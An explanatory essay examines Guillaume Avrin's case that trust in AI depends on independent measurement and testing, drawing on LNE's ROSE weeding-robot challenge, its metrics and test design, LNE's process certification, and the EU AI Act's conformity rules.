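# Guillaume Avrin's case for measurement and testing as the basis of trustworthy AI

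## Who Guillaume Avrin is and what he argues

Guillaume Avrin is a French engineer and former public official who argues that people can trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system only if independent bodies have measured it with agreed metrics and repeatable tests. He studied engineering at CentraleSupélec and Arts et Métiers, earned a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, and then ran the AI evaluation department of the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public metrology and testing laboratory. The OECD's *Guillaume Avrin*, a biographical note from his time there, says he coordinated METRICS, a consortium of 17 European centres that test robots, and headed the French delegation to the European committee on AI standards. On 26 January 2023 the French government (2023) appointed him national coordinator for AI, in charge of coordinating the national AI strategy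 across ministries. He left in June 2025. The following month ActuIA, a French magazine about AI, reported that he had joined Arlequin AI, a Paris start-up that builds tools for analysing the web and social networks, to run sales and public-sector business.

The state inspection report *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025) traces LNE to 1901, when it opened inside the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers to carry out the measurements and tests that industry needed. Since 2005 it has also steered the national network of ten metrology laboratories. At the end of 2024 it had nearly 600 staff and about 5,000 customers, and its biggest contract was checking breathalysers for the Interior Ministry. It earns nearly 80% of its income itself, and a state subsidy supports its public-service work. LNE began its AI work in 2008. Avrin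 reported a total of more than 950 evaluations in 2021, and LNE (2025) reported more than 1,500.

Metrology is the science of measurement, including how far anyone can rely on a measured result. A greengrocer's scale illustrates its main terms. If the greengrocer weighs one bag of apples five times and the readings agree, the measurement has repeatability, which is agreement between results when the same team repeats a measurement under the same conditions. If an inspector then weighs the bag on another scale and gets nearly the same figure, it also has reproducibility, which is agreement under changed conditions, such as another laboratory or operator. Neither reading is exact, so a careful inspector also reports the measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value is likely to lie, such as 1,000 grams plus or minus five. A sloping counter, which may throw the reading off,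 is an influencing factor, a condition of use that changes how well the device performs. The maker promises good readings only within an operating domain, the range of conditions that here means a level surface and loads up to a certain limit. To check the scale, the inspector needs a brass weight of known mass. The counterpart in AI is ground truth, the reference answers, usually made by human annotators, against which evaluators score a system's outputs. Because the inspector works for neither the greengrocer nor the customer, the check is a third-party evaluation.

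### The argument in four steps

Avrin gave the fullest account of his reasoning in an interview that ActuIA published on 5 March 2021, while he was at LNE. He covered it again, more drily, in *Artificial intelligence evaluation* (Avrin, 2023), an article for the engineering encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur that came out on 10 February, two weeks after his appointment as coordinator. The English versions of both are translations from French. According to the encyclopedia, its English version is a machine translation and only the French is binding. The interview's translation is rough in places ("corner squares" for corner cases, "field truth" for ground truth), so no argument should depend on a single English word.

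He does not number his premises, but they fall into an order:

1. Buyers will not adopt AI systems that they cannot compare.
2. Nobody can read the inner workings of a learned system, or prove formally that it does its job, so only experiment remains.
3. An intelligent system's worth lies in adapting to varied conditions. An evaluator must therefore characterise the operating domain along with the score.
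4. Trust in the system therefore depends on its results in tests that represent the conditions of use.

Some of this was LNE's position before Avrin published it under his own name. In May 2018, LNE's unsigned page *Evaluating artificial intelligence* already said that confidence in AI depends on rigorous evaluation. It also said that a robot's aptitude lies in its adaptability, in nearly the same words Avrin used three years later.

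### Do buyers wait for measurements?

In the 2023 article, Avrin argues that evaluation gives end users the guarantees they need to accept AI and common references for choosing between products. He says it also gives developers a benchmark to guide their work and a way to prove their lead over competitors. He made a similar point to ActuIA in 2021, saying that supply had driven the AI market so far and that commercial success would require something to bring supply and demand together. Neither passage explains why buyers need an outside evaluator, but LNE does in an undated description of its services. It says that customers lack the means to run every test a product needs, and that developers will be tempted to test the cases in which their product does well.

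The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, which drives out the sellers of good cars. The mechanism is sound, but it is less clear that it describes the AI market, and LNE's own accounts are evidence against it. De Mercey and Pillet found that the laboratory's commercial AI business declined in 2024, when public contracts ended and nothing made up for them. LNE conceded to the inspectors that this business had not materialised and that demand came more from public authorities. Its AI research did better, with 19 study contracts worth about €1.15 million that year.

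The inspectors attribute some of the weakness to uncertainty about the EU AI Act, especially among small firms. So the figures do not refute Avrin, since companies may well want a comparison and still decline to pay a laboratory for one. But his premise is too strong as a general claim about buyers, because consumers took up ChatGPT from late 2022 without any independent certificate to consult. It is more believable for hospitals and railways, which have to answer for the failures of what they buy. Avrin's department also sold the evaluations he was describing as necessary.

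A buyer who wants to compare systems needs to know how precise their scores are as well as how they rank. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) treat a dataset as a measuring instrument with its own precision. They complained that researchers commonly compare two systems on a dataset without reporting whether it is precise enough to measure the difference. If two translation systems score 91 and 90, each with an uncertainty of two points, the buyer has learned almost nothing about which is better. The market argument therefore depends on published uncertainties as much as on published scores.

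### Is experiment all that remains?

Avrin uses "black box" to mean a system whose internal workings are inaccessible, whether physically, logically or because no human can follow them. He told ActuIA that with such systems it is generally impossible to explain the decisions, interpret the rules behind them or formally prove the functionality. The remaining option is input-output testing, in which the tester presents the system with a planned series of stimuli, records what it does and compares that with a reference. This evaluates the system as a whole, without trying to determine how much each part contributes to its intelligence.

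The point about formal proof has held up fairly well. Researchers can prove certain properties of small neural networks, for instance that a network for avoiding aircraft collisions will give a particular warning when the aircraft are in a precisely defined geometry. But a proof needs a specification, and nobody can define mathematically what counts as a pedestrian in every possible image. Most of the tasks that Avrin's department tested also lacked a mathematical specification to prove anything against.

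Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal components of a trained network compute, has weakened the premise more. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced parts of the computation inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and showed, among other things, that it selects candidate rhymes before it writes a line of verse. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is enough to make the unqualified 2021 statement that the rules are not interpretable out of date.

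It weakens Avrin's conclusion much less. The Anthropic researchers checked their account by altering the model's internal activity and watching whether the output changed as predicted, which is itself an experiment. An evaluator also can't work out how often a system would fail across a thousand roads from an explanation of one decision. Interpretability could help most in choosing the tests. If it showed that a lane-keeping system relied on painted markings, an evaluator would know to add roads with worn paint. The premise should then be the weaker claim that experiment remains indispensable, rather than that it is the only method left.

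Evidence about a model can also come from sources other than its internals or tests. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, recommends analysing a model's behaviour without opening it, but relies on the developer to explain how the model came about, its known limitations and the tasks it does badly. By 2023, Avrin himself accepted more than experimental evidence, naming auditing and testing as two generic approaches to assessment.

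### Hardness and the driving test

Avrin defends black-box testing with two comparisons. The first comes from LNE's ordinary work. He told ActuIA that a laboratory establishes a material's hardness by experiment, either to supplement a calculation from the chemical composition or because it cannot make that calculation. In his view, measurement normally comes after the fact and does not require a theory first.

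The comparison with steel answers anyone who thinks we can't measure a system without understanding its mechanism, but it is a poor guide to how much testing is enough. A technician presses a hard point into a piece of steel under a known load, measures the dent and repeats this in a few places. Those few measurements can describe the whole piece because well-made steel is nearly uniform. AI systems, as Avrin describes them, lack this regularity. He says their behaviour is often non-linear and non-deterministic. In the same interview, he reported seeing no real improvement in their resistance to adversarial attacks, in which a few almost imperceptible changes to an image make a vision system misread it. A system can therefore handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a person. Developers may also update software a week after it is tested, whereas a steel sample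 stays the same.

Avrin's second comparison is with people, who he says are black boxes too. We recognise a face without being able to list its features, and the state licenses us to drive after a practical test. But that test takes thirty minutes, while an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres before approval. He therefore sees the main difficulty as the size of the test environment, meaning which influencing factors to vary and in what steps, and treats the black box as secondary.

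A half-hour driving test is enough for a person because the examiner can rely on background knowledge about human beings. Candidates share a visual system and a body with every driver who came before them, have spent years not walking into things, and have strong reasons to avoid a crash. Someone who handles a roundabout in drizzle will almost certainly recognise a cyclist in sunshine, so the test only needs to sample a few skills. None of that background knowledge applies to a machine, which may handle the roundabout perfectly and still miss a cyclist carrying a ladder.

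Without it, the evaluator has to rely on statistics. Suppose a vehicle fails with probability *p* on any given kilometre. The chance that it completes *n* kilometres without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 5,000 faultless kilometres rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates worse than about one in 1,700 kilometres, assuming that the kilometres were independent and typical of later use. Human drivers cover millions of kilometres between serious crashes, so Avrin's several thousand kilometres cannot show that a vehicle matches them. Evaluators have to seek out difficult situations, many of them in simulation, and the approval of such vehicles has become a specialism with its own methodology, as in the French white paper by Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues (2024), *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes*.

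So a test that is enough for a human is not enough for a machine. Avrin's conclusion still holds, since he drew the same distinction himself, but the analogy doesn't justify the reassurance it seems to offer.

### The conditions behind a score

The third premise guards against tests that are repeatable but irrelevant. According to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023), the word "benchmark" first referred to fixing a rifle to a bench and comparing the spread of several identical shots, which was more repeatable than using a marksman. But fixing the rifle to a bench also removed the conditions in which people actually fire one.

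In the 2023 article, Avrin contrasts intelligent systems with conventional machines, which engineers judge on performance within an operating domain they have fully specified beforehand. People want an intelligent system because it copes when conditions vary, so the evaluator has to find out which conditions it can handle. A detector that finds 95% of pedestrians overall might find 99% by day and 70% at night in rain, and a night-bus operator needs the separate figures. The contrast is a little overdrawn, since brakes also have to work on ice. But engineers can use physics to estimate roughly how brakes will behave between two tested temperatures, while evaluators have no such theory for interpolating between tests of a learned system.

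That makes the domain difficult to cover. Ten influencing factors with five settings each yield nearly ten million combinations. De Mercey and Pillet report that LNE's simulator can run several million variations of an environment. A physical test track can manage a tiny fraction of that. Avrin accepts that the sampling will always be limited and that simulation trades realism for completeness. A harder objection is that an evaluator can vary only the factors somebody has listed, so even 100% coverage depends on human judgement about what might matter.

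This bears directly on the fourth premise. Avrin told ActuIA that confidence in a black-box system "depends directly on the results of evaluations conducted on representative test data". But a test score cannot show that the test data are representative. He also distinguishes unusual scenes that could really occur, which are a matter of robustness and can be included in a test, from deliberate attacks, which call mainly for other protections, including cybersecurity. Good results on representative data therefore justify a useful but limited trust in a system, covering ordinary use within a known domain.

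### What "soft" metrology means

Avrin's two main texts seem to conflict on what kind of measurement the metrology of AI involves. In the interview, he calls it "soft" and "more functional than quantitative, more attentive to robustness than to performance". In the abstract of the 2023 article, he asks for metrics that give quantitative and repeatable measurements.

The most likely explanation is that "soft metrology" was already a technical term, although Avrin does not define it and the link is an inference. Pointer (2003), in *New Directions*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, defined it as the objective quantification of properties that human perception determines, such as the creaminess of food or the gloss of a surface. The method is to collect people's judgements, measure something physical, and build a model that predicts the judgements from the physical measurements.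 Krynicki (2006), in *Introduction to “Soft” Metrology*, extended the term to software usability, behaviour and intelligence. The term was also used in France, where the 2015 International Congress of Metrology had a poster section headed "Métrologie sensorielle – Soft Metrology", which included *Metrology of human-based measurements* (2015). In all these uses, "soft" describes the property being studied, and the results are still numerical.

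On this reading, "functional" in the interview refers to measuring how well a system does a job, and "quantitative" refers to the older habit of checking a machine against a fixed specification. The rest of the interview fits this reading, since Avrin also asks for accurate and precise multidimensional metrics and for calculated coverage rates. LNE promises its customers objective quantitative criteria on the same undated page where it says that evaluators should measure aptitude "mainly on the functional level". Evaluators can easily express robustness as a number too, for example as the drop in a system's score when it starts to rain.

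Some of the difficulty remains. Krynicki noted that metrologists were reluctant to accept soft metrology, chiefly because of its subjectivity, and he cited a circular remark he credited to Alfred Binet, author of an early intelligence test, that intelligence is what the test measures. Avrin comes close to the same circularity when he says that the variability a system can handle both makes it intelligent and measures how intelligent it is. His composite metrics also need weights, and metrology cannot determine how many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for detecting one more pedestrian.

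The two texts are hardest to reconcile on explainability. In 2021 Avrin told ActuIA that it was difficult to assess objectively whether a decision was explainable or ethical, because there was no reference system or tools to quantify it. In 2023 he listed explainability, along with performance and robustness, among the things on which evaluation promised reliable, quantitative results. One can read the first remark as a description of the state of the art and the second as a programme. But before explainability could be measured, someone would have to define what the scale measures, whereas a transcription system can be scored against a reference text and a thermometer can measure the temperature in a robot's test chamber.

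## How a test is designed and run

Avrin described LNE's procedure in *Review of Challenge Initiatives*, a set of slides dated 23 November 2020. The evaluators plan the evaluation by defining the task, listing the influencing factors and choosing the metrics. They then build the test environments and data, collect the ground truth, run the systems, compare the outputs with the ground truth and analyse the errors. For each new campaign they revise the plan and repeat the steps.

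His department was then applying this procedure to weeding robots in the ROSE Challenge, which LNE ran with INRAE, France's agricultural research institute, from 2018 to 2021. Three French ministries and the national research agency had set up the challenge to help halve pesticide use. Farmers could already buy machines that hoe between rows of crops, but clearing the row itself without herbicide often meant weeding by hand, as Barbosa and Da Costa (2019) explained in *Désherbage intra-rang*. Four teams, called BIPBIP, PEAD, ROSEAU and Weedelec, built robots to clear a 10 cm-wide strip along the line of seed. Regnier, Avrin and colleagues (2021) described in detail how the evaluators tested these robots in *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes*.

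### One function or the whole job

An evaluator has to define the task precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a system has done it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once ran a contest in which software had to detect and follow topics in the news. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro write in an OECD chapter that the contest's central concepts were vague, its goals were beyond what the technology could do, and it stopped after three rounds.

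ROSE had three tasks: finding the plants, destroying the weeds, and doing the whole job on a plot. In the terms of Avrin's slides, the first two are functionality benchmarks, which test one ability in as much isolation as possible, and the third is a task benchmark, which tests everything together. His own example is a robot asked for a glass of water. Separate functionality benchmarks test whether it can understand the order, detect obstacles and grasp the drink, and the task benchmark tests whether it can fetch the glass.

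A farmer mostly cares how well a robot does the whole job, but engineers can't tell from a poor overall result what to repair. Good results on the separate functions can also mislead, because errors accumulate from one function to the next. For example, a robot that found 90% of the weeds and destroyed 90% of those it found would clear only 81% of the weeds.

To test weeding separately from detection, the ROSE organisers put a yellow plastic disc at the foot of each weed and a blue one at the foot of each crop plant, so even a robot that was bad at recognising plants could find its targets. The layout rules required one to three weed discs between neighbouring crop plants, some of them less than 3 cm from a crop, so that every team faced similar difficulty. The whole-job test had no discs, and the evaluators also measured each team's choice of when to weed. If a team weeded too early, its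 robot might not see the weeds, and if it waited too long, they might be too big to destroy.

### Preparing a fair field

The test took place on four hectares at Montoldre in central France. Before each campaign, the organisers heat-treated the seedbed to kill the weeds already in it. A contractor then sowed maize or beans with four known weeds (mustard, chamomile, ryegrass and goosefoot), at 27 weed seeds per metre of row in the 2020 campaign. The organisers assigned the plots to the teams at random. Each plot was 46.5 metres long, with 10 metres for adjusting the robot, 10 for the test with discs and 23 for the whole job, and short buffers between them. The organisers weeded another plot with herbicide to show what conventional treatment would achieve.

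The organisers controlled the density and distribution of the weeds by sowing them. They could not control the weather, so they measured it, along with light, soil moisture and soil temperature, and accounted for these readings in their analysis. The teams could see the measurements and choose their test day. This is realistic up to a point, but a farmer with a large area to weed can't always wait for good light.

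The teams also helped to write the test. They and the organisers spent the first six months agreeing on the plots, tasks, metrics and data formats, then tried out the protocol in two dry runs in 2018 and 2019 before any scores counted. This probably made the test more workable and harder for a losing team to dispute. It also weakened the evaluator's independence a little, since the four developers might all prefer a plan that left out anything none of their robots could do. The funders limited that risk by insisting on real plants in an open field.

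### People as the reference

For the detection task, all four robots photographed the same rows in random order and within a short time of one another, to keep the weather similar. Each system labelled its own images, and its team handed them over soon afterwards. Human annotators then labelled 250 images per participant, drawn at random from those the robots had collected. They outlined every visible plant, marked it as a crop or a weed, and recorded its growth stage and, where possible, its name. Two people annotated 10% of the images so the organisers could compare their work.

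Messina and colleagues point out that human performance often counts as 100% by definition, because people make the reference answers and remove the cases they are unsure about. ROSE annotators could mark a plant as indeterminate in rare cases, but a farmer may especially want to know what the robot does with plants that puzzle an expert.

For the weeding tasks, the ground truth was a count of plants before and after the robot passed. The counting was laborious. Barbosa mentions up to 4,700 ryegrass stems in *Robotics and sensors at the Service of Ecophyto*, a set of LNE slides. Two trained operators counted independently, and if their totals differed by more than 10%, a third operator resolved the discrepancy.

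Regnier and colleagues state no measurement uncertainty for the counts or any other result, although the 10% rule allows counting errors large enough to matter. Suppose the operators count 1,000 weeds before the robot passes and 200 after, a kill rate of 80%. If each count is wrong by 5%, in opposite directions, the true rate could be as low as 78% or as high as 82%, and the test could not distinguish a robot that scored 79% from one that scored 81%. The organisers could have estimated this uncertainty from their double counts and double annotations. Leaving it out is a real weakness for a laboratory that specialises in metrology, and Welty and colleagues criticised the same omission in AI datasets.

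### What a single error rate hides

The choice of metric can change a result more than the choice of system. In the machine translation campaigns that Messina and colleagues reviewed, systems succeeded about 35% of the time on a metric that accepted only one correct translation, and more than 70% of the time when people judged the output.

ROSE scored detection with the Estimated Global Error Rate (EGER). The software first pairs each plant that the system reported with a plant that the annotators outlined, choosing the pairing that leaves the fewest pixels outside the overlaps. A pair with different labels, such as a weed reported as maize, is a confusion. A reported plant with no partner is a false alarm, and an annotated plant with no partner is a miss. Then, adding up over all the images,

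EGER = Σ(C + FP + FN) / ΣR

where C, FP and FN are the costs of the confusions, false alarms and misses, and R is the number of reference plants.

If a system makes 12 confusions, 18 false alarms and 30 misses on 200 plants, and every error has a weight of 1, its EGER is 60/200, or 0.30. In ROSE, confusions had a weight of 2, which makes sense if a confusion is regarded as both a miss and a false alarm. With that weight, the system's EGER rises to 0.36.

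| Invented system | Confusions | False alarms | Misses | EGER with unit costs | EGER with ROSE's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With unit costs the three are equal, but they would not be to a farmer. B finds every plant but also reports 60 that do not exist, so its hoe may waste some time on bare soil. C mislabels 60 plants. If it mistakes weeds for maize, the weeds survive, and if it mistakes maize for weeds, the robot destroys part of the harvest. ROSE's costs put C last but are still the same for both kinds of confusion.

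The organisers also calculated results separately for crops and weeds, along with precision (the share of reported plants that are right) and recall (the share of real plants that the system finds and labels correctly). A's precision is 84% and its recall is 79%. Two outlines need to share only one pixel to be eligible as a pair, so a system can get credit for a plant it has located too imprecisely for a hoe working within 3 cm of a crop stem. With only 200 plants, sampling error puts the 95% range around A's 15% miss rate at about 10% to 20%, even if the errors are independent.

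The last step in Avrin's procedure is error analysis, which examines individual mistakes to find out when they happen. The annotators' notes on growth stage help with this. If 25 of A's 30 misses were seedlings, its developers would know what to work on, and a farmer would know to wait a week.

### Field trials and recorded data

Avrin's METRICS consortium applied the ROSE method in four European competitions, for weeding, healthcare, inspection and assembly robots. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the European Commission's summary of the project's final year, the 17 partners attracted more than 100 teams and evaluated more than 50 robots in the field. Individual contests were small, with 10 teams in the first official weeding campaign and 11 in the second.

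Every METRICS campaign had two parts. In the field campaign, robots worked in a physical environment. In the cascade campaign, teams ran their software remotely on data recorded by the robots in the field. Recorded data are cheap to reuse and give every team exactly the same input, so the test is highly repeatable. However, the images don't change in response to the software's decisions, so a cascade campaign can test whether the software recognises a weed but not whether the machine destroys it.

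Messina and colleagues compared eight NIST and LNE campaigns with 36 AI benchmarks and found the campaigns closer to real life but less reproducible. The ROSE field trial had this problem in 2020, when the pandemic moved it from early summer to October. Regnier and colleagues concede that the different weather made the results harder to interpret. If a robot did better in 2020 than in 2019, the evaluators could not easily tell how much of the gain came from the robot. Barbosa's slides include a photograph of bare ground with the caption "No plant here ! ?" and the remark that organisers can control many parameters but not the weather. METRICS took a step towards reproducibility by adding a second weeding site, with different soil, at Cornaredo in Italy.

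Avrin (2023), in *Evaluation campaigns*, a section of his encyclopedia article, asked for objective evaluation, repeatable measurement and reproducible experiments. The published record of ROSE falls short of what a buyer would want from such a campaign. The 2021 paper describes the method but gives no performance results, which the organisers planned to release after the last campaign. LaBRI's *Challenge Rose-BipBip*, a notice from one of the winning team's laboratories, names BIPBIP as the winner without giving a score. In 2019 Barbosa and Da Costa reported detection scores of 92% for beans and 96% for maize, and 75% and 84% for locating the stems, but these were BIPBIP's own figures. The team had put its camera in an opaque tunnel with LED lighting, a sensible way to remove daylight as an influencing factor, but it still listed detecting and weeding "in all conditions" as future work.

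### Keeping the test from the developer

A developer who has the test images can train on them, and the system may then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Avrin told ActuIA in 2021 that evaluators must keep their test data physically and logically separate. ROSE did this for detection by requiring systems to submit their answers before the annotators had made the reference answers.

Even when the answers to a test on recorded data are secret, a team that can submit hundreds of times can gradually fit its model to the test images by keeping every change that raises its score. A weed-recognition contest on the CodaLab platform in 2022 guarded against this by limiting the final stage to three days and three submissions. It also used training images from 2019 and test images from 2021, which came from the same field under different conditions.

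METRICS partners released *The ACRE Crop-Weed Dataset* (2023), which contains 1,000 annotated images from the weeding competition. Researchers can now check and build on that work, but developers can also train on the images, so an evaluator needs new ones for the next serious test.

For common objects such as road signs, Avrin prefers reference databases that the developer has no part in making. For a very rare disease, however, he said the developer may be the only organisation in the world with any data. His fallback is for the evaluator to take cases that the developer did not use in training and alter them with noise, disturbances and transformations. This is much better than no test, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's account of what it trained on. Altered copies also have the same gaps as the originals. If every scan came from one hospital's machine, adding noise will not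 show how well the system works on scans from another machine.

Secret test data can also be unrepresentative. In *CropCraft*, Bertoglio, Pierre and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 700 images from the ROSE and METRICS trials at Montoldre. They scored it by dividing the overlap between the areas it marked as weeds and the actual weed areas by the total area covered by either. The model scored 59.8% on other images from Montoldre and 48.9% on a public collection of maize images from elsewhere. The score of a model trained on the public collection fell further, from 62.2% on that collection to 18.4% on the Montoldre images. A test on unseen images from a familiar field can therefore greatly overestimate how well a system will do on another farm.

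### More conditions than anyone can test

Suppose five factors affect a weeding robot: light, soil moisture, weed species, growth stage and ground slope. With only four levels of each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, conditions. The upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, from the driving test, applies to each condition separately. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 faultless trials per condition, or about 307,000 in total. At 50 trials a day, the testing would take nearly 17 years.

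Evaluators can avoid brute-force testing by choosing a set of just 16 trials that includes every pairing of levels for any two of the five factors. These trials will expose many faults that depend on one factor or on two together, but may easily miss one that depends on three, such as a robot failing only on ryegrass seedlings in low sun on wet soil. Alternatively, evaluators can pool the results. If they run one trial in each of the 1,024 conditions and see no faults, they can put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the average failure rate, provided that the conditions occur equally often in real use. They would still know almost nothing about the failure rate in any single condition, since one faultless trial rules out only rates above 95%.

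Avrin told ActuIA that the sampling must be limited but fine enough "to guarantee the absence of aberrant reactions". No finite set of trials on a black box can guarantee that; at most, it can provide a limit like the one above. His practical answer is simulation, which also lets testers stage accidents that nobody would risk with a real machine. LNE adds that running every test in a real environment would be prohibitively expensive.

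The *CropCraft* study gives an idea of how much results can differ between simulated and real images. Bertoglio and colleagues built a program that generates artificial fields with every plant already labelled, so no annotators are needed. A model trained only on these images scored an average of 96.1% across crops, weeds and background on new artificial images, and 70.0% on real ones from Montoldre. For weeds alone, its score fell from 91.9% to 38.5%. The researchers put the gap between simulation and reality at about 10 points, but they were comparing this model with models trained on real images. The 26-point drop matters more to an evaluator, because a laboratory that tested the model only in simulation would have reported 96.1%.

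Some of that drop occurred because the artificial fields contained purslane, knotgrass and dandelion, while the weeds at Montoldre were the four that the ROSE organisers had sown. Better plant models would probably narrow the gap. The model had also trained on the same simulator that produced its high score, so the drop may be smaller for a system developed on real fields. But in any simulator, three million faultless runs put the failure rate below about one in a million only for the simulated world. An evaluator can apply that figure to a real field only after checking that the simulator and the field give similar results under the same conditions.

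LNE has partly returned to physical tests. Its LEIA programme, for which it won government funding in 2021, began with a platform for testing software on data and in simulation. In May 2024, LNE opened LEIA Immersion, where real robots operate in detailed simulated surroundings (DirectIndustry, 2024). Evaluators there no longer have to model the robot's sensors and motors, but they still have to decide what to put in its surroundings.

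## Independent evaluation, certification and the EU AI Act

LNE launched an AI certificate in July 2021, while Avrin ran its AI department. LNE's auditors examine how a company builds its AI systems and leave the testing to the company. The certificate does not require trials like those in ROSE, whose organisers needed four years and four hectares of farmland to test four weeding robots.

### Auditing a process and testing a product

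A restaurant inspector audits a process by reading the fridge log and watching the cooks wash their hands, while a laboratory tests a product by checking the restaurant's chicken for salmonella. A well-run kitchen can still serve chicken that was bad on delivery, and one clean sample is weak evidence about next month's chicken.

AI evaluators face the same choice between testing products and auditing processes. A test measures how often a system fails, but the result applies only to the version tested. A company's good practices carry over to the next version, though auditing them doesn't produce a failure rate. Delaborde (2023) set out both approaches in *AI Processes Certification*, when she headed LNE's department for AI evaluation and cybersecurity. She listed the cost of testing, the differences between sectors and the test methods themselves as possible obstacles to certifying products,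 and LNE chose to certify processes.

### What LNE certifies

LNE convened a working group in autumn 2020 to draft the standard. According to ActuIA, its members included Orange, Thales, Schneider Electric and Capgemini, along with smaller firms such as Scortex, Arcure and Axionable, and LNE took public comments on a draft until 21 May 2021. LNE describes the group as representative of developers, evaluators and users, but several members sell AI, and the published list includes no consumer organisation or trade union.

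Delaborde described the four processes that the standard covers. In design, the developer must write down the specifications and agree acceptance criteria with the customer. In development, it must state the intended operating domain and check that its data are representative and well annotated. In evaluation, it must identify the influencing factors, make its measurements repeatable and its experiments reproducible, test in real operating conditions, and keep the roles of developer and evaluator separate. In maintenance, it must make sure the system still meets its specifications after deployment. LNE's auditors read the documents, visit the company and list any departures from the standard, and a committee then decides whether to grant the certificate. The auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company has to renew the certificate after three years.

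These requirements turn much of Avrin's method into rules for developers, but they don't give buyers the independent measurement he argues for. LNE's page advertising the certificate, *Certification of processes for AI*, lists confidence in a system's performance among the benefits for buyers. It also states that the standard sets no requirements for the AI functions themselves. One certified company could sell a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians and another a detector that finds 80%. Both would keep their certificates if each had agreed its target with a customer and documented its tests properly.

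The scheme includes a product sheet stating each system's performance and operating domain, so a buyer comparing two systems may at least see a figure for each. But each developer produced its own figure, possibly on quite different test data. A good audit makes such figures more believable but doesn't make them comparable, although Avrin had recommended certification to give users objective criteria for choosing.

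### The cost to start-ups

In the 2021 interview, ActuIA asked Avrin whether certification should be compulsory even for systems such as recruitment software, and whether the cost might hold back start-ups. He replied that certification would be a competitive advantage rather than a hindrance, and that its cost would be reasonable given the stakes. He added that the working group had specified results rather than methods to avoid slowing innovation.

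By "results" Avrin meant objectives for the process, such as representative test data, not a score that the system has to achieve. ActuIA later used the word differently when it reported that LNE verifies "the way things are done, not the results obtained". A company may meet Avrin's objectives in whatever way it likes, so a small company doesn't have to buy prescribed tools, but it does have to work out for itself what will satisfy the auditor.

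Avrin never said whether certification should be compulsory, but his main reply works only if it is voluntary, because a certificate sets a company apart only while its rivals lack one. If every company must have one, it becomes a cost of entering the market, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from smaller firms. For example, a hypothetical €20,000 audit would take 4% of the revenue of a start-up earning €500,000, but 0.04% of the revenue of a company earning €50 million.

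There is little evidence on whether the advantage is real. Axionable, a company of 50 people, received the first certificate, so small firms can manage the audit. However, Axionable had spent months helping to write the standard. In a testimonial chosen by LNE, a research manager at the road builder Colas says that certification reassured potential customers. Gambelli (2022), speaking from the industry side, advised standards bodies not to artificially stimulate the market for certification and training.

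Public money now covers part of the cost. In May 2024 Avrin, by then national coordinator, told a hearing at Paris city hall that the EU's testing and experimentation facilities had a budget of €300 million, with member states sharing the cost, and four consortia with more than 60 partners (transcript in Ville de Paris, *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, 2024). In the English version of the 2021 interview, he had expected about €3 billion. The four consortia cover farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. LNE coordinates the French partners in three of them and passes the subsidy on to small European companies as a discount on its services. Those services include certification as well as tests, as shown by the entry *Certification of AI processes by LNE* in the catalogue of AgrifoodTEF, the farming facility. The need for a discount suggests that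 the cost is heavier than Avrin implied.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on the companies ("providers") that put "high-risk" AI systems on the market. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose (for example, sorting job applications), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, whose failure could endanger people.

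Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". This is the closest the Act comes to Avrin's programme, but it does not oblige anyone to produce a method by a given date.

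Until there are agreed methods, a provider can choose a flattering metric. For example, the maker of the invented system C could count every mistake equally and truthfully declare half the error rate calculated with ROSE's weights.

Harmonised standards could close that gap. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Article 43 sets out who checks conformity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July 2026 and postponed the dates.

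| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Identifying people in a crowd by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III uses | Sorting job applications, scoring borrowers | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
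| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Software that looks for tumours | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | A weeding robot | Whoever the sector's own law requires | Set by the sector's law; for machinery, new AI requirements are due by 2 August 2028 |

Recruitment software, the example ActuIA raised with Avrin, therefore needs no outside assessor. For most Annex III systems, the Act relies on developers not to test only the cases where their systems do well, a temptation LNE warned of. National authorities can investigate later. Many of Avrin's favourite examples fall outside these rules. Cars have their own approval law, and the Omnibus moved machinery, which includes most field robots, to its own sectoral regime.

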